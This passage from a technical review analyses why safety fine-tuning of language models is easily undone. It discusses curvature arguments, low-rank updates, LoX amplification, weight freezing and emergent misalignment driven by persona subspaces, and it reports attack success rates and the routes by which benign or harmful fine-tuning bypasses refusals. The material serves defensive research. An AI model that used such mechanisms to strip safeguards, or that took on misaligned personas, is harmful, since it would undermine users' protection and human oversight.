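F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes to the weights alter the model's answers. Its eigenvalues give the curvature, or how steeply the loss rises, in each direction. A direction here is a pattern of change across many weights, not a singular direction of one weight matrix.

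Suppose that only d of the n directions are sharply curved, with curvature at most λ. On average, a random move of length η puts a fraction d/n of its squared length into those directions, so the expected loss is at most about ½λη²d/n. If d is 1,000 and n is 7 billion, that fraction is one in seven million, and lowering d reduces the expected loss further. This is the strongest objection to the third step, because it implies that benign fine-tuning should be almost harmless.

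### How curvature could steer training into safety

The theory's answer is that training does not move at random. Even if the first steps of fine-tuning avoid the sharp directions, the path can bend into them. This happens under three conditions:

- The curvature of the safety loss is concentrated in a few directions.
- The first fine-tuning gradient is nearly at right angles to those directions.
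- As training proceeds, the gradient turns towards them. The constant γ measures how strongly it does so.

A model with two weights shows how this works. Let a be a weight that does not affect safety and b one that does. Both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is

```
L = −a − c·a·b
```

At first, increasing a lowers this loss and changing b does nothing, so training moves only a. Once a is positive, increasing b also lowers the loss, and the pull on b is c·a. After a short time t, a is about t and b is about ct²/2. If the safety loss is ½λb², it has grown to

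```
λc²t⁴ / 8
```

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. In the general case too, the distance the path moves into the sharp directions grows with t², and the loss grows with the square of that distance, so the loss grows with t⁴. If the theory is right, a defence that removes the overlap with safety only at the start of training will fail, because the path later bends back into the sharp directions.

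The law rests on strong assumptions. It describes smooth, continuous training over a short time, whereas real training takes separate steps and usually relies on momentum. The proof also leaves an error term that grows with t³. For short times t³ is larger than t⁴, so the law does not follow unless the safety loss is almost exactly quadratic, as in the two-weight example. (A further requirement is that training has lasted long enough for the bending to outweigh any small overlap at the start.)

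The experiments tested only parts of the theory. The first experiment estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that a few eigenvalues dominated. But an estimate from 100 examples can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so the low rank is partly due to the method. The experiment also did not compare safety with another ability.

The second experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and measured how much each update overlapped with the sharp directions. In full-parameter training, openly harmful examples and bad financial or medical advice overlapped more than ordinary tasks. But a hundred Alpaca examples chosen for their damage to safety raised Llama's harmfulness score from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale, even though their overlap was not clearly higher than that of benign data. A hundred mathematics problems, which counted as benign, also raised Qwen's score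 from 1.24 to 3.42. With adapters, overlap did not clearly predict harm.

Neither experiment measured γ, which would have required too much computation, or tracked the loss of safety over time, so the bending and the fourth-power law remain untested. One result from Guo and colleagues fits the theory's second condition. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 benign examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, and its attack success rate still rose above 52% in every version. Choosing examples with little initial conflict did not preserve safety, although this does not show that curvature was the reason.

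### Curvature before and after an attack

Guo and colleagues also measured the curvature directly, using refusals to harmful requests and, as a control, answers to science questions. Before any extra safety training, the strongest direction accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science answers. The curvature was therefore more concentrated for refusals, but the difference in the estimated number of important directions was not large (8 for refusals and 11 for science answers).

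Other results fit the theory less well. Safety training lowered the peak curvature about a hundredfold in most layers, so the aligned model was in a flat region, not a sharp one. Training on 100 benign examples then raised the curvature in the last layer's MLP by a factor of 11.2 for refusals, compared with 1.2 for science. Guo and colleagues conclude that benign training breaks a narrow pathway near the output that turns recognition of harm into a refusal.

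The change in curvature may be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. If a model refuses with probability p, the gradient of log p shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, and this kind of curvature shrinks in proportion to (1 − p)². Raising p from 50% to 95% therefore lowers the curvature a hundredfold without any other change in the network, and a later drop in p would raise it again. This does not explain why the rise was largest in the last layer, so the location of the rise could still be informative.

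To test where the damage occurred, Guo and colleagues copied activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But that activation almost completely determines the next token, so copying it should restore nearly all of the preference wherever the damage occurred.

### Do fine-tuning attacks erode the strongest directions?

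The fourth step of the argument says that fine-tuning attacks work by cancelling the directions that carry refusals. Perin and colleagues tested this with two ratios:

```
R_align = ‖Proj(ΔW_align)‖ / ‖ΔW_align‖
R_ft    = ‖Proj(ΔW_align + ΔW_ft)‖ / ‖ΔW_align + ΔW_ft‖
```

ΔW_align is the safety update and ΔW_ft is the later fine-tuning update. Proj keeps only the part of a matrix along the k strongest output directions of ΔW_align, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of a matrix's energy. If R_ft / R_align is below 1, those directions make up a smaller share of the total change after fine-tuning than before.

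Perin and colleagues fine-tuned their four DPO models on mathematics problems from GSM8K.

| DPO examples | Attack success after fine-tuning (%) | R_ft / R_align, k = 10 | R_ft / R_align, k = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | 53 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| 32,800 | 32 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 45,000 | 36 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 65,600 | 15 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

More safety training generally made the model more robust, and models that kept a higher ratio lost less safety. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Perin and colleagues report 33% for the model with 22,500 examples in the text but 53% and 47% in the tables. They interpret the falling ratio as erosion of the safety directions.

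However, the ratio also falls if fine-tuning leaves those directions alone and adds changes elsewhere, because the denominator grows. Suppose the fine-tuning update is s times as large as the safety update, is unrelated to it, and has its energy evenly distributed over all output directions. If a share f of those directions belongs to the k strongest, then

```
R_ft² = (R_align² + f·s²) / (1 + s²)
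```

The next table compares the measured R_ft with the values this formula gives for the matrix shapes of Llama-2-7B. The only fitted number is s, which is 2.3 for the model with 22,500 examples and 1.45 for the one with 65,600.

| k | 22,500 examples, measured | Dilution alone | 65,600 examples, measured | Dilution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
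| 500 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2,000 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Dilution alone reproduces the measurements almost exactly. The two values of s may also explain why more DPO examples helped. If the mathematics training moved both models about equally far, the larger DPO run produced a safety update about 1.6 times as large as the smaller run's.

Ponkshe and colleagues found the same even distribution in other models. The share of a fine-tuning update that lay along the strongest safety directions rose in proportion to the number of directions included, whether the model was trained on mathematics or on harmful answers, so neither kind of update was concentrated in those directions. These are averages over many matrices, so they do not exclude a small, precise cancellation in a few places. But the measured ratios are not evidence of one, and Wei and colleagues found that freezing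 the safety-critical weights hardly stopped fine-tuning attacks, which counts against it.

Safety training may also be easy to remove for a reason that does not involve directions. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), Ji and colleagues (2024) describe language models as elastic. Each dataset a model has learned from pulls its behaviour back with a force proportional to the dataset's size and to how far the model has moved from it. Because there is far more pretraining text than safety data, a model rebounds towards its pretrained behaviour once further training disturbs it. This account also predicts that more safety data should help, whatever the rank of the update.

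### Strengthening instead of spreading

If the first four steps held, spreading safety over more directions should make it more robust. The remedy that Perin and colleagues derived from their results does something else. Low-rank extrapolation, or LoX, amplifies the strongest directions of the safety update without any further training:

```
W_LoX = W_base + ΔW_align + α Proj(ΔW_align)
```

Setting α to 1.25 makes the chosen directions 2.25 times as strong. Perin and colleagues amplified six directions per matrix in the model trained on 65,600 DPO examples, then fine-tuned it on five datasets.

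| Fine-tuning data | Attack success without LoX (%) | With LoX (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 11 | 0 |
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 32 | 9 |
| Dolly (everyday instructions) | 52 | 7 |
| 100 harmful examples | 63 | 9 |
| 10 examples of an obedient persona | 84.3 | 42.3 |

The model could still learn new tasks. Its accuracy on GSM8K after fine-tuning was 36.5%, compared with 37.1% without LoX. The persona result is much less certain than the others because its three runs gave 12%, 38% and 77%.

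LoX helped less in other models. In the Llama model trained on 22,500 DPO examples, it lowered attack success from 47% to 13% after training on mathematics, but only from 69% to 56% after training on Alpaca. The persona attack succeeded more often with LoX than without it. In two versions of Mistral-7B, LoX lowered attack success after training on Alpaca by three percentage points, although it worked well against the persona attack.

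These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that concentration itself causes fragility, because LoX makes the update more concentrated, yet the refusals lasted longer. If six directions held 10% of an update's energy, they would hold 36% after amplification, and the stable rank would fall. Jain and colleagues had also used extrapolation to make their models more resistant to jailbreaks, but they scaled up all of ΔW, which leaves its rank and concentration unchanged.

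A simpler explanation is the margin by which a model prefers refusing to complying. If fine-tuning lowers this preference by 3 units, a model that starts at 2 will comply and one that starts at 5 will still refuse, regardless of how many directions contribute to the preference. Guo and colleagues observed such a shift. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusing still grew through the layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended higher.

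Perin and colleagues' own explanation is also about distance. They mapped the attack success rate at many weight settings around the aligned model. The model lay in a narrow valley of safe behaviour, close to an unsafe region, and LoX moved it to a wide, flat area farther from that region.

They also varied the number of amplified directions. The table shows the results for the persona attack, averaged over three runs.

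| Directions amplified | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | α = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97.6% | 93.6% | 46.7% | 42.3% |
| 100 | 77.0% | 54.6% | 7.3% | 37.6% |
| 500 | 69.3% | 49.6% | 58.0% | 68.3% |
| All | 51.0% | 85.7% | 84.7% | not tested |

At the lowest strength, amplifying more directions gave better protection. But amplifying more directions at a given α also makes the total change larger, so the improvement may come from the larger change rather than from spreading. At higher strengths the advantage disappeared, and amplifying every direction at 1.25 made the model's answers meaningless. After Alpaca training, six directions gave the best protection at every strength.

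Amplification can make a model less helpful even when it stays coherent. Before any fine-tuning, LoX lowered the 65,600-example model's helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale and reduced some of its refusals to a single "No". Its protection also weakened under heavier training, as one would expect if LoX adds a safety margin. When Perin and colleagues trained on Dolly for longer and at a higher learning rate, the most helpful model with LoX answered 33% of harmful requests, compared with 60% without it. LoX gave no benefit at the highest learning rate for mathematics.

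## The argument that low rank reflects a simple behaviour

The symptom reading starts from the behaviour and rests on three claims: refusal is simple to specify, training on a simply specified behaviour produces a concentrated update, and such a behaviour is easy to remove whether or not its update is concentrated. The first claim needs a definition of "simple" that does not depend on rank.

### Four measures of simplicity

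One measure is how few numbers training has to adjust. To estimate it, researchers confine training to a random subspace:

```
θ = θ₀ + Pz
```

Here θ₀ is the original weights, P is a fixed random matrix, and training changes only the d entries of z. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. Finding its exact value is intractable for a neural network, so researchers try a range of values (*Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, 2023). *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that training 200 numbers was enough for RoBERTa to reach the 90% threshold on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Pretraining lowered the intrinsic dimension, and larger models tended to have lower ones.

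A related experiment trains randomly chosen weights and freezes the rest. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 such weights can close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands can close 95% of it.

The smallest adapter rank that teaches a behaviour is a second measure, but it is coarse at the low end. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that even a rank-1 adapter for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has about three million trainable parameters. Two behaviours that both need only rank 1 could therefore differ greatly in how much information training has to store.

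The third measure is the fewest training examples, and the fourth is the length of the shortest description. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the fourth as

```
C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the weights θ
```

This definition puts the other measures on one scale, because a few compressed training examples, a small adapter and a prompt all count as parts of such a program. With a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, Olmo3-32B solved 72.2% of the GSM8K mathematics problems. Without adaptation, the pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6%. No method can compute the shortest length exactly, so each reported length is an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following,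 but not refusals.

### How the argument becomes circular

The claim that a refusal update has low rank because refusal is simple cannot be tested if the low rank is itself the evidence that refusal is simple. The same explanation would fit any low-rank update.

*Safety at One Shot* comes close to this when it reports that safety has an intrinsic dimension below 20. The figure is a rank, because it comes from adding the strongest directions of a safety gradient to a damaged model and counting how many are needed to restore its refusals, rather than from training in a random subspace. Each direction also contains thousands of numbers. The appendix gives a higher count, with refusals nearly back to their original level at 50 directions.

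Using the smallest sufficient adapter rank as evidence partly avoids circular reasoning, because that rank comes from a different training run than the update it is meant to explain. But the two runs may not make the same change. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) compared a rank-1 adapter with the strongest direction of a full-parameter update, both from reinforcement learning on reasoning. The cosine similarity between them was negligible, although their output directions matched better than their input directions.

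The claim is testable if simplicity is defined by the number of examples needed to learn a behaviour, or by its description length, and rank is measured separately. Simple behaviours should then produce more concentrated updates than complex ones. Altaf's controls give mixed evidence. Scrambled text, which teaches little, produced the most concentrated updates, but updates from ordinary articles and code were about as concentrated as those from instructions.

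### Why uniform refusals give concentrated gradients

The second claim has a derivation behind it. For one token of one example, the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix is an outer product, a column times a row:

```
G = δxᵀ
```

Here x is the layer's input and δ is the error, which records how the loss would change with each entry of the layer's output. The gradient for a batch is the sum of these products. Suppose that harmful requests share an input feature a and refusals share an error b, so that example i has the input a + ξᵢ and the error b + εᵢ. The sum is then

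```
Σ δᵢxᵢᵀ = n·baᵀ + b(Σξᵢ)ᵀ + (Σεᵢ)aᵀ + Σεᵢξᵢᵀ
```

The first term is the same rank-one matrix added n times, so its size grows in proportion to n. If the individual parts ξᵢ and εᵢ are independent with mean zero, they partly cancel, so each of the other terms grows only in proportion to √n.

As a small case, let each example have one token, and let the individual parts have four times the energy of the shared parts in both the input and the error. If the shared parts have an energy of 1, a single example's gradient has an energy of 5 × 5 = 25, and the shared term makes up only 1 of that. For n examples, the shared term has an energy of n² and the rest about 24n, so the shared term's portion is n/(n + 24):

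| Examples | Energy in the shared term |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 100 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

With 100 examples, the gradient has a stable rank of about 1.15. If the examples shared nothing, the stable rank would be above 60 in a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs. So a shared direction can dominate the gradient even if it is a small part of each example's gradient.

In practice the individual parts are not independent. Requests about fraud share features that requests about weapons lack, so each topic adds a term that grows with its number of examples. The result should be one dominant direction and several weaker ones, much like the common core and topic-specific features that Joad and colleagues found in activations.

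The derivation is not specific to harm or to short rules, so it should apply to any dataset whose examples share a feature and an error. A shared answer format could provide both. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) measured the gradients of adapters on competition mathematics, comparing supervised training on worked answers with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

| | Effective gradient rank, supervised | GRPO | Cosine similarity between steps, supervised | GRPO |
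|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.6 | 21.8 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.8 | 7.7 | 0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 | 8.8 | 0.85 | −0.03 |

The supervised gradients had a low rank and kept pointing in the same direction, even though the answers solved different problems. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports an even lower effective rank of 1.3 for the gradients of rank-16 adapters on image classification and language-understanding tasks. Concentrated gradients are common in supervised training, so finding them for refusals is weak evidence that refusal is unusually simple.

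### Where optimizers depart from the derivation

The derivation describes one gradient, but an update is the result of many optimizer steps. Most developers train language models with Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size. On the first step, this leaves only the sign of each entry, a fact that Nadaf (2026) uses in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Taking signs can destroy concentration:

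```
 9    3            1    1
 3   -0.1    →     1   -1
```

The matrix on the left would have rank one if its last entry were 1, and even with the small disturbance its stable rank is only 1.01. The matrix of signs has a stable rank of 2, the highest possible for its shape. Where the shared term is weak, the noise determines an entry's sign, and Adam then gives that entry the same weight as the others. On later steps Adam also averages recent gradients, which cancels some of this noise.

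The gradient also changes as the model learns. Once refusals become likely, the shared error b shrinks, and the differences between examples make up more of the gradient. A finished update should therefore be less concentrated than the first gradient. This may be one reason Xue and Mirzasoleiman's full-parameter refusal training produced updates with a stable rank of 40 to 100, even though the first gradient could have been close to rank one.

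Taking many steps can also have the opposite effect, because the argument about examples applies to steps too. If the gradients of 1,000 equally large steps have an average cosine similarity of 0.04, the shared part of their sum has about 40 times the energy of the rest. Noisy training can therefore produce a concentrated update if some direction persists across steps.

### Restoring refusals with one example

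*Safety at One Shot* offers the most direct evidence on how few examples it takes to train a model to refuse. It first fine-tuned chat models on 100 harmful questions with answers, which removed most of their refusals. It then trained the damaged models for ten passes on a single example, a question about bypassing security checks answered with a two-sentence refusal. An algorithm had picked this example from 256 candidates.

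| Attack success rate (%) | Original model | After harmful training | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

The repair also worked after 1,000 harmful examples, and it hardly affected other skills. A Llama model trained on mathematics together with 100 harmful examples solved 84.7% of GSM8K problems both before and after the repair. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, the attack success rate fell from 96.4% to zero.

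The result depended on the choice of example. After the attack, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 95.2% of harmful requests. A refusal of a general request lowered this to between 0 and 0.3%, while a refusal about malware lowered it only to 16.4% and one about personal financial advice to 15.2%. This fits the derivation, since a general request may contain more of what harmful requests have in common and less that is specific to one topic.

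*Safety at One Shot* attributes the recovery to the low rank of safety gradients. Their ten strongest directions held from 75% of the energy in Llama 2 to 90% in Qwen2.5. But a gradient cannot have more directions than the text has tokens, so any short text gives a low-rank gradient. The reported figures probably describe a longer text or a batch, though, because even 1,000 directions held only 99% of the energy in Llama 2. The paper also does not compare safety gradients with gradients from harmless examples.

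A second measurement compared the output directions of one example's gradient with those of the average gradient over the whole set of examples. For three general examples, the overlap was between 0.75 and 0.94, where 1 means that one set of directions lies inside the other. A high overlap would explain why one example can replace many, but the score depends on how many directions each set includes, and the paper's formula sets no cutoff. A batch of 256 requests and refusals probably has enough tokens to fill all 4,096 output directions of a Llama 2 layer, and any set of directions overlaps perfectly with a complete set. The values are therefore hard to interpret.

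The recovery is more convincing than this explanation. The example is about 800 bits of plain text, so the repair has a very short description, apart from the training code. However, every model had been safety-trained before the attack, so the experiment shows that refusal is simple to specify for a model that used to refuse. This may not be true of a model that has seen only raw text.

The starting model can make a large difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed about five million bits to bring the pretrained Olmo3-7B to its best score on GSM8K. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved the score little further. Post-training had included the GSM8K training data, which may explain part of the difference. A comparable test for safety would start from a base model and count the examples needed for it to refuse reliably while still answering harmless requests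 that look suspicious.

One-example recovery also does not favour the symptom reading over the cause reading. If refusals depend on a few directions, a single example might be enough to restore those directions.

### Learning to reason with 13 numbers

If low rank reflects simplicity, complex behaviours should need larger updates. Mathematical reasoning seems a good test, because no short rule solves word problems. But Morris and colleagues taught a model to reason this way with updates far smaller than a rank-1 adapter.

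Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the two strongest directions of each weight matrix and mixes them using fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the weights of this mixture, and many matrices can share the same few numbers. The update to each matrix has a rank of at most two. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the results on GSM8K were:

| Trained numbers | Accuracy with reinforcement learning | With supervised training |
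|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes. The method needed more numbers on harder problems, where 196 gave 87% of the average improvement from full-parameter training across six tests.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and that training changed only its style, for example by making its answers longer. Some of their other results are consistent with this. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters, and Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, in which case part of the improvement would come from easier access to memorised material.

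*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result with ordinary adapters. Rank-32 adapters were trained on only 100 problems to imitate models trained with reinforcement learning. The adapters matched those models' accuracy on two mathematics tests while changing less than half a percent of the weights.

These results support the idea that a small update can reflect what a model already knows. They also show that the number of trainable dimensions a behaviour needs depends on the training method as well as the behaviour. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning did to reach the same accuracy. Morris and colleagues attribute this to supervised training making the model learn every detail of a worked answer's wording, whereas a reward carries only information about success.

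How complex a behaviour looks also depends on which dimensions are trained. Sehanobish and Lovering used reinforcement learning to train 10,000 entries of an adapter for the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Training randomly chosen entries raised accuracy on GSM8K from 9.5% to 9.8%. Training entries chosen for their consistent gradients raised it to 64.2%, slightly above the 62.8% reached by training the whole adapter. A random subspace can therefore make a behaviour look much more complex than it is.

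### Broad misalignment from a rank-1 adapter

Emergent misalignment is another behaviour that seems too broad for a small update. After fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, some models give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a single rank-1 adapter. The model's results on a standard test of harmful requests changed little, so the new behaviour was not just a loss of refusals.

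*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found emergent misalignment in models that had never had safety training, so it is also not just the removal of that training. The paper traced it to a few activation features that represent misaligned personas, and reported that a few hundred benign examples restored good behaviour.

Differences in answer length may partly explain why this repair looks so easy. Rao and colleagues at first saw misalignment drop sharply after only 40 examples of good advice, but these answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared.

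Nadaf looked for the persona before any harmful fine-tuning by giving Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and comparing the activations. In each of four subject areas, the differences defined a four-dimensional subspace. The subspaces from different areas had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

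The mechanism for broad misalignment was therefore present before the narrow training. Its origin is less certain, because Nadaf started from an instruction-tuned model, and removing the subspace also prevented the model from learning the narrow task. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) matched persona features to pretraining documents and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on their content did. A feature can thus originate in one kind of data and be activated by training on another.

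A description of malicious answers to every possible question would be enormously long without a language model, but if a model already represents a malicious character, the instruction to act like that character is short. The same applies to reasoning and probably to refusal, since Kazemi and colleagues found neurons that separated harmful from harmless requests even in base models. The symptom reading is therefore more plausible if "simple" means that the behaviour has a short description given what the model has already learned.

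This revision makes the explanation less specific to safety, because many useful behaviours are simple in this sense. It also suggests comparing refusals with a harmless behaviour that post-training added and that took about as many examples to teach. Tests such as MMLU are a worse control because they mostly measure knowledge from pretraining. Refusals could be easier to lose than that knowledge because the model learned them later, rather than because they are simpler.

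Nadaf's results also weaken the link between a simple behaviour and the rank of ΔW. In the published misaligned models, the persona component made up only 0.3% of the weight update's energy, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment. Blocking the weight gradients along the persona subspace during training barely changed the share of misaligned answers, which was 26.6% with blocking and 26.7% without. A behaviour can therefore depend on a few directions in the activations without producing an obvious low-rank component in the weights.

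### From simple to easily removed

The third claim, that a simply specified behaviour is easy to remove, does not follow from the first two. If an update has a short description, so does its reversal, but this helps only an attacker who knows ΔW. It also does not explain why benign fine-tuning weakens refusals.

Shared errors may explain some of the accidental damage. Instruction datasets consist mostly of requests followed directly by answers. If the errors on these examples all push the model towards starting to answer, that part of the gradient will grow with the number of examples, and it may oppose the direction that produces refusals. This would be consistent with Cao and colleagues' finding that Alpaca weakened refusals more reliably than mathematics problems did. It remains a conjecture, because a model is already likely to answer harmless requests, so the shared error could be very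 small.

### Can a by-product still be a cause?

Evidence that refusal is a simple behaviour cannot rule out an additional effect of rank. Even if simplicity explains both the low rank and the fragility, the low rank could make the fragility worse.

A defender of the symptom reading can reply that the change needed to stop a refusal may not depend on rank at all. Suppose a later layer measures refusal along an output direction r, so that an update adds s = rᵀΔWx to the refusal score for an input x. The smallest weight change that cancels this score is

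```
−s · rxᵀ / (‖r‖² ‖x‖²)
```

Its size is s / (‖r‖ ‖x‖), and its rank is one whatever the rank of ΔW. If r and x are both (1, 1), the score is the sum of the entries of ΔW, and these two updates both give a score of 4:

```
 1   1         2   0
 1   1         0   2
```

The first update has rank one and the second has rank two. Subtracting 1 from every entry reduces both scores to zero. Half of the second update's energy remains but no longer affects this request. The second update started with twice the energy of the first. At equal energy, the rank-one update would give the higher score and take a larger change to cancel. This agrees with Perin and colleagues' finding that amplifying a few directions can make refusals last longer.

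This reply assumes one kind of request and one direction along which later layers read refusal. If several separate signals could each trigger a refusal, cancelling one would leave the others able to do so. Ten detectors that gave the same result on every request would produce the same refusals as one, so a model could gain this protection without learning a more complicated rule. A narrower form of the objection therefore still holds, with redundancy as the additional cause. A higher rank would not guarantee redundancy, because the extra directions might have no effect on refusals.

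## What each reading predicts about attacks, and what tests found

The cause and symptom readings agree about much of what happens when someone attacks a model's refusals, so many experiments cannot decide between them.

| Prediction | Cause reading | Symptom reading | Can a test decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short fine-tuning run removes refusals | Yes | Yes | No, shared |
| Deleting a small, well-chosen part of the weights removes refusals | Yes | Yes | No, shared |
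| Equally simple harmless habits are as easy to remove | Yes, if their updates are as concentrated | Yes | No, shared |
| Protecting the critical weights protects safety | Yes | Not necessarily | Only if protection fails |
| Harmful updates run through the same directions as safety updates | Yes | Not necessarily | Only if they do not |
| For the same refusals, removal costs more when the safety update has a higher rank | Yes | No | Yes |
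| A richer safe behaviour resists removal even when a low-rank adapter taught it | No | Yes | Yes |

Under both readings, a simple behaviour should leave a concentrated update, so they make the same prediction about harmless habits. If protecting the critical weights doesn't stop attacks, that weakens the cause reading, but success wouldn't rule out the symptom reading, because a simple behaviour can also depend on a few weights. Comparing the directions of harmful and safety updates has the same limitation.

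### Freezing the critical weights

Removing less than 3% of the weights in Llama-2-7B-chat stopped nearly all its refusals. If fine-tuning attacks damage the same weights, freezing them should make the attacks less effective. Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores and trained the rest on 10, 50 or 100 Alpaca examples. The table gives the attack success rate after training.

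| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.61% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.22% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.83% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.05% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.27% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

With ten examples, freezing about 48% of the weights cut the attack success rate from 53% to 34%. With 100 examples, freezing the same share made no difference, and freezing two thirds of the weights still left the rate at 89%.

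The critical 3% of weights came from roughly the top 5% by safety score, so even the smallest frozen set probably contained nearly all of them. The benefit of freezing with ten examples may also have little to do with safety. Freezing any half of a model's weights can reduce how much it learns from ten examples, and Wei and colleagues report no run with randomly chosen weights frozen.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) includes a control of this kind for whole layers. It tested SPPFT, a defence that freezes a middle band of layers, which its developers identified as "safety layers", and trains the rest. The control froze an equally wide band higher in the network. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the two versions' refusal rates differed by only a few hundredths in all four models. In Llama-2-7b-chat, freezing the higher band worked better. In one comparison, the control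 refused only 4% to 15% of harmful requests, so neither band gave much protection.

Freezing was more effective in an experiment by Kim, Won and colleagues (2026, *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*). They fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on a benign task and tested it with plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak prompt. The average attack success rate was 53.8% with nothing frozen, 34.0% with 10% of the weights frozen, 21.4% with 30% and 18.4% with 50%.

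The training data may explain why this result is better than Wei and colleagues'. Kim and colleagues mostly used mathematics, medical and science questions, and Cao and colleagues found that training on mathematics and medical questions damages refusals less than training on Alpaca.

Kim and colleagues also tested SN-Tune, a defence that protected safety neurons making up at most 1% of the model in their setup. Attacks succeeded more often with SN-Tune than with unrestricted training in all six models they compared. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate was 54.4% with SN-Tune and 9.3% with unrestricted training. Protecting a few neurons is unlikely to cause that much damage by itself. Kim and colleagues chose learning rates separately for each method, which may have contributed to the difference, so comparisons between defences need care.

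### How training gets round frozen weights

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. This may take only a small change, because every component adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal score is above 3. On a harmful request, the critical weights contribute 5 and everything else contributes 1, for a total of 6. If the critical weights are frozen, training can still lower the other contribution from 1 to −3, which brings the total to 2, so the model no longer refuses.

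Training can also change earlier layers so that the frozen weights receive a weaker input. If that input falls to a fifth of its former strength, the frozen weights contribute 1 instead of 5, and the total is again 2.

There is some evidence for both routes. Cao and colleagues' classifiers could still detect harmful requests after benign fine-tuning, which suggests that the change came after the model had recognised the harm. *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of a change in the representation itself. The accuracy of classifiers trained on Llama-2-chat-7B's original activations for harmful requests with safe responses fell by more than 10% in every layer after adapter training. Both findings can be correct, because Li and colleagues averaged the activations over many tokens, while Cao and colleagues used those at the end of the request.

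The failure of freezing counts against a simple form of the cause reading, in which attacks succeed by overwriting a few critical weights. Wei and colleagues offer another form, in which the critical weights are so sparse that new routes can easily bypass them. But in the example, training has to lower the score by more than 3 whether the original score of 5 comes from one weight or from 500 weights that contribute 0.01 each. Sparsity makes bypassing easier only if a less sparse mechanism would produce a stronger signal or have several independent ways to trigger a refusal.

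### Do harmful and safety updates use the same directions?

If harmful training reversed the safety update, it should change the model along the same directions. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this in two Llama models (3.2 1B and 2 7B) and three Qwen2.5 models (1.5B, 3B and 7B). They took the k strongest output directions of the alignment update, which is the finished assistant's weights minus the base model's, as the columns of a matrix U. They then split each later update into two parts:

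```
ΔW = UUᵀΔW + (I − UUᵀ)ΔW
```

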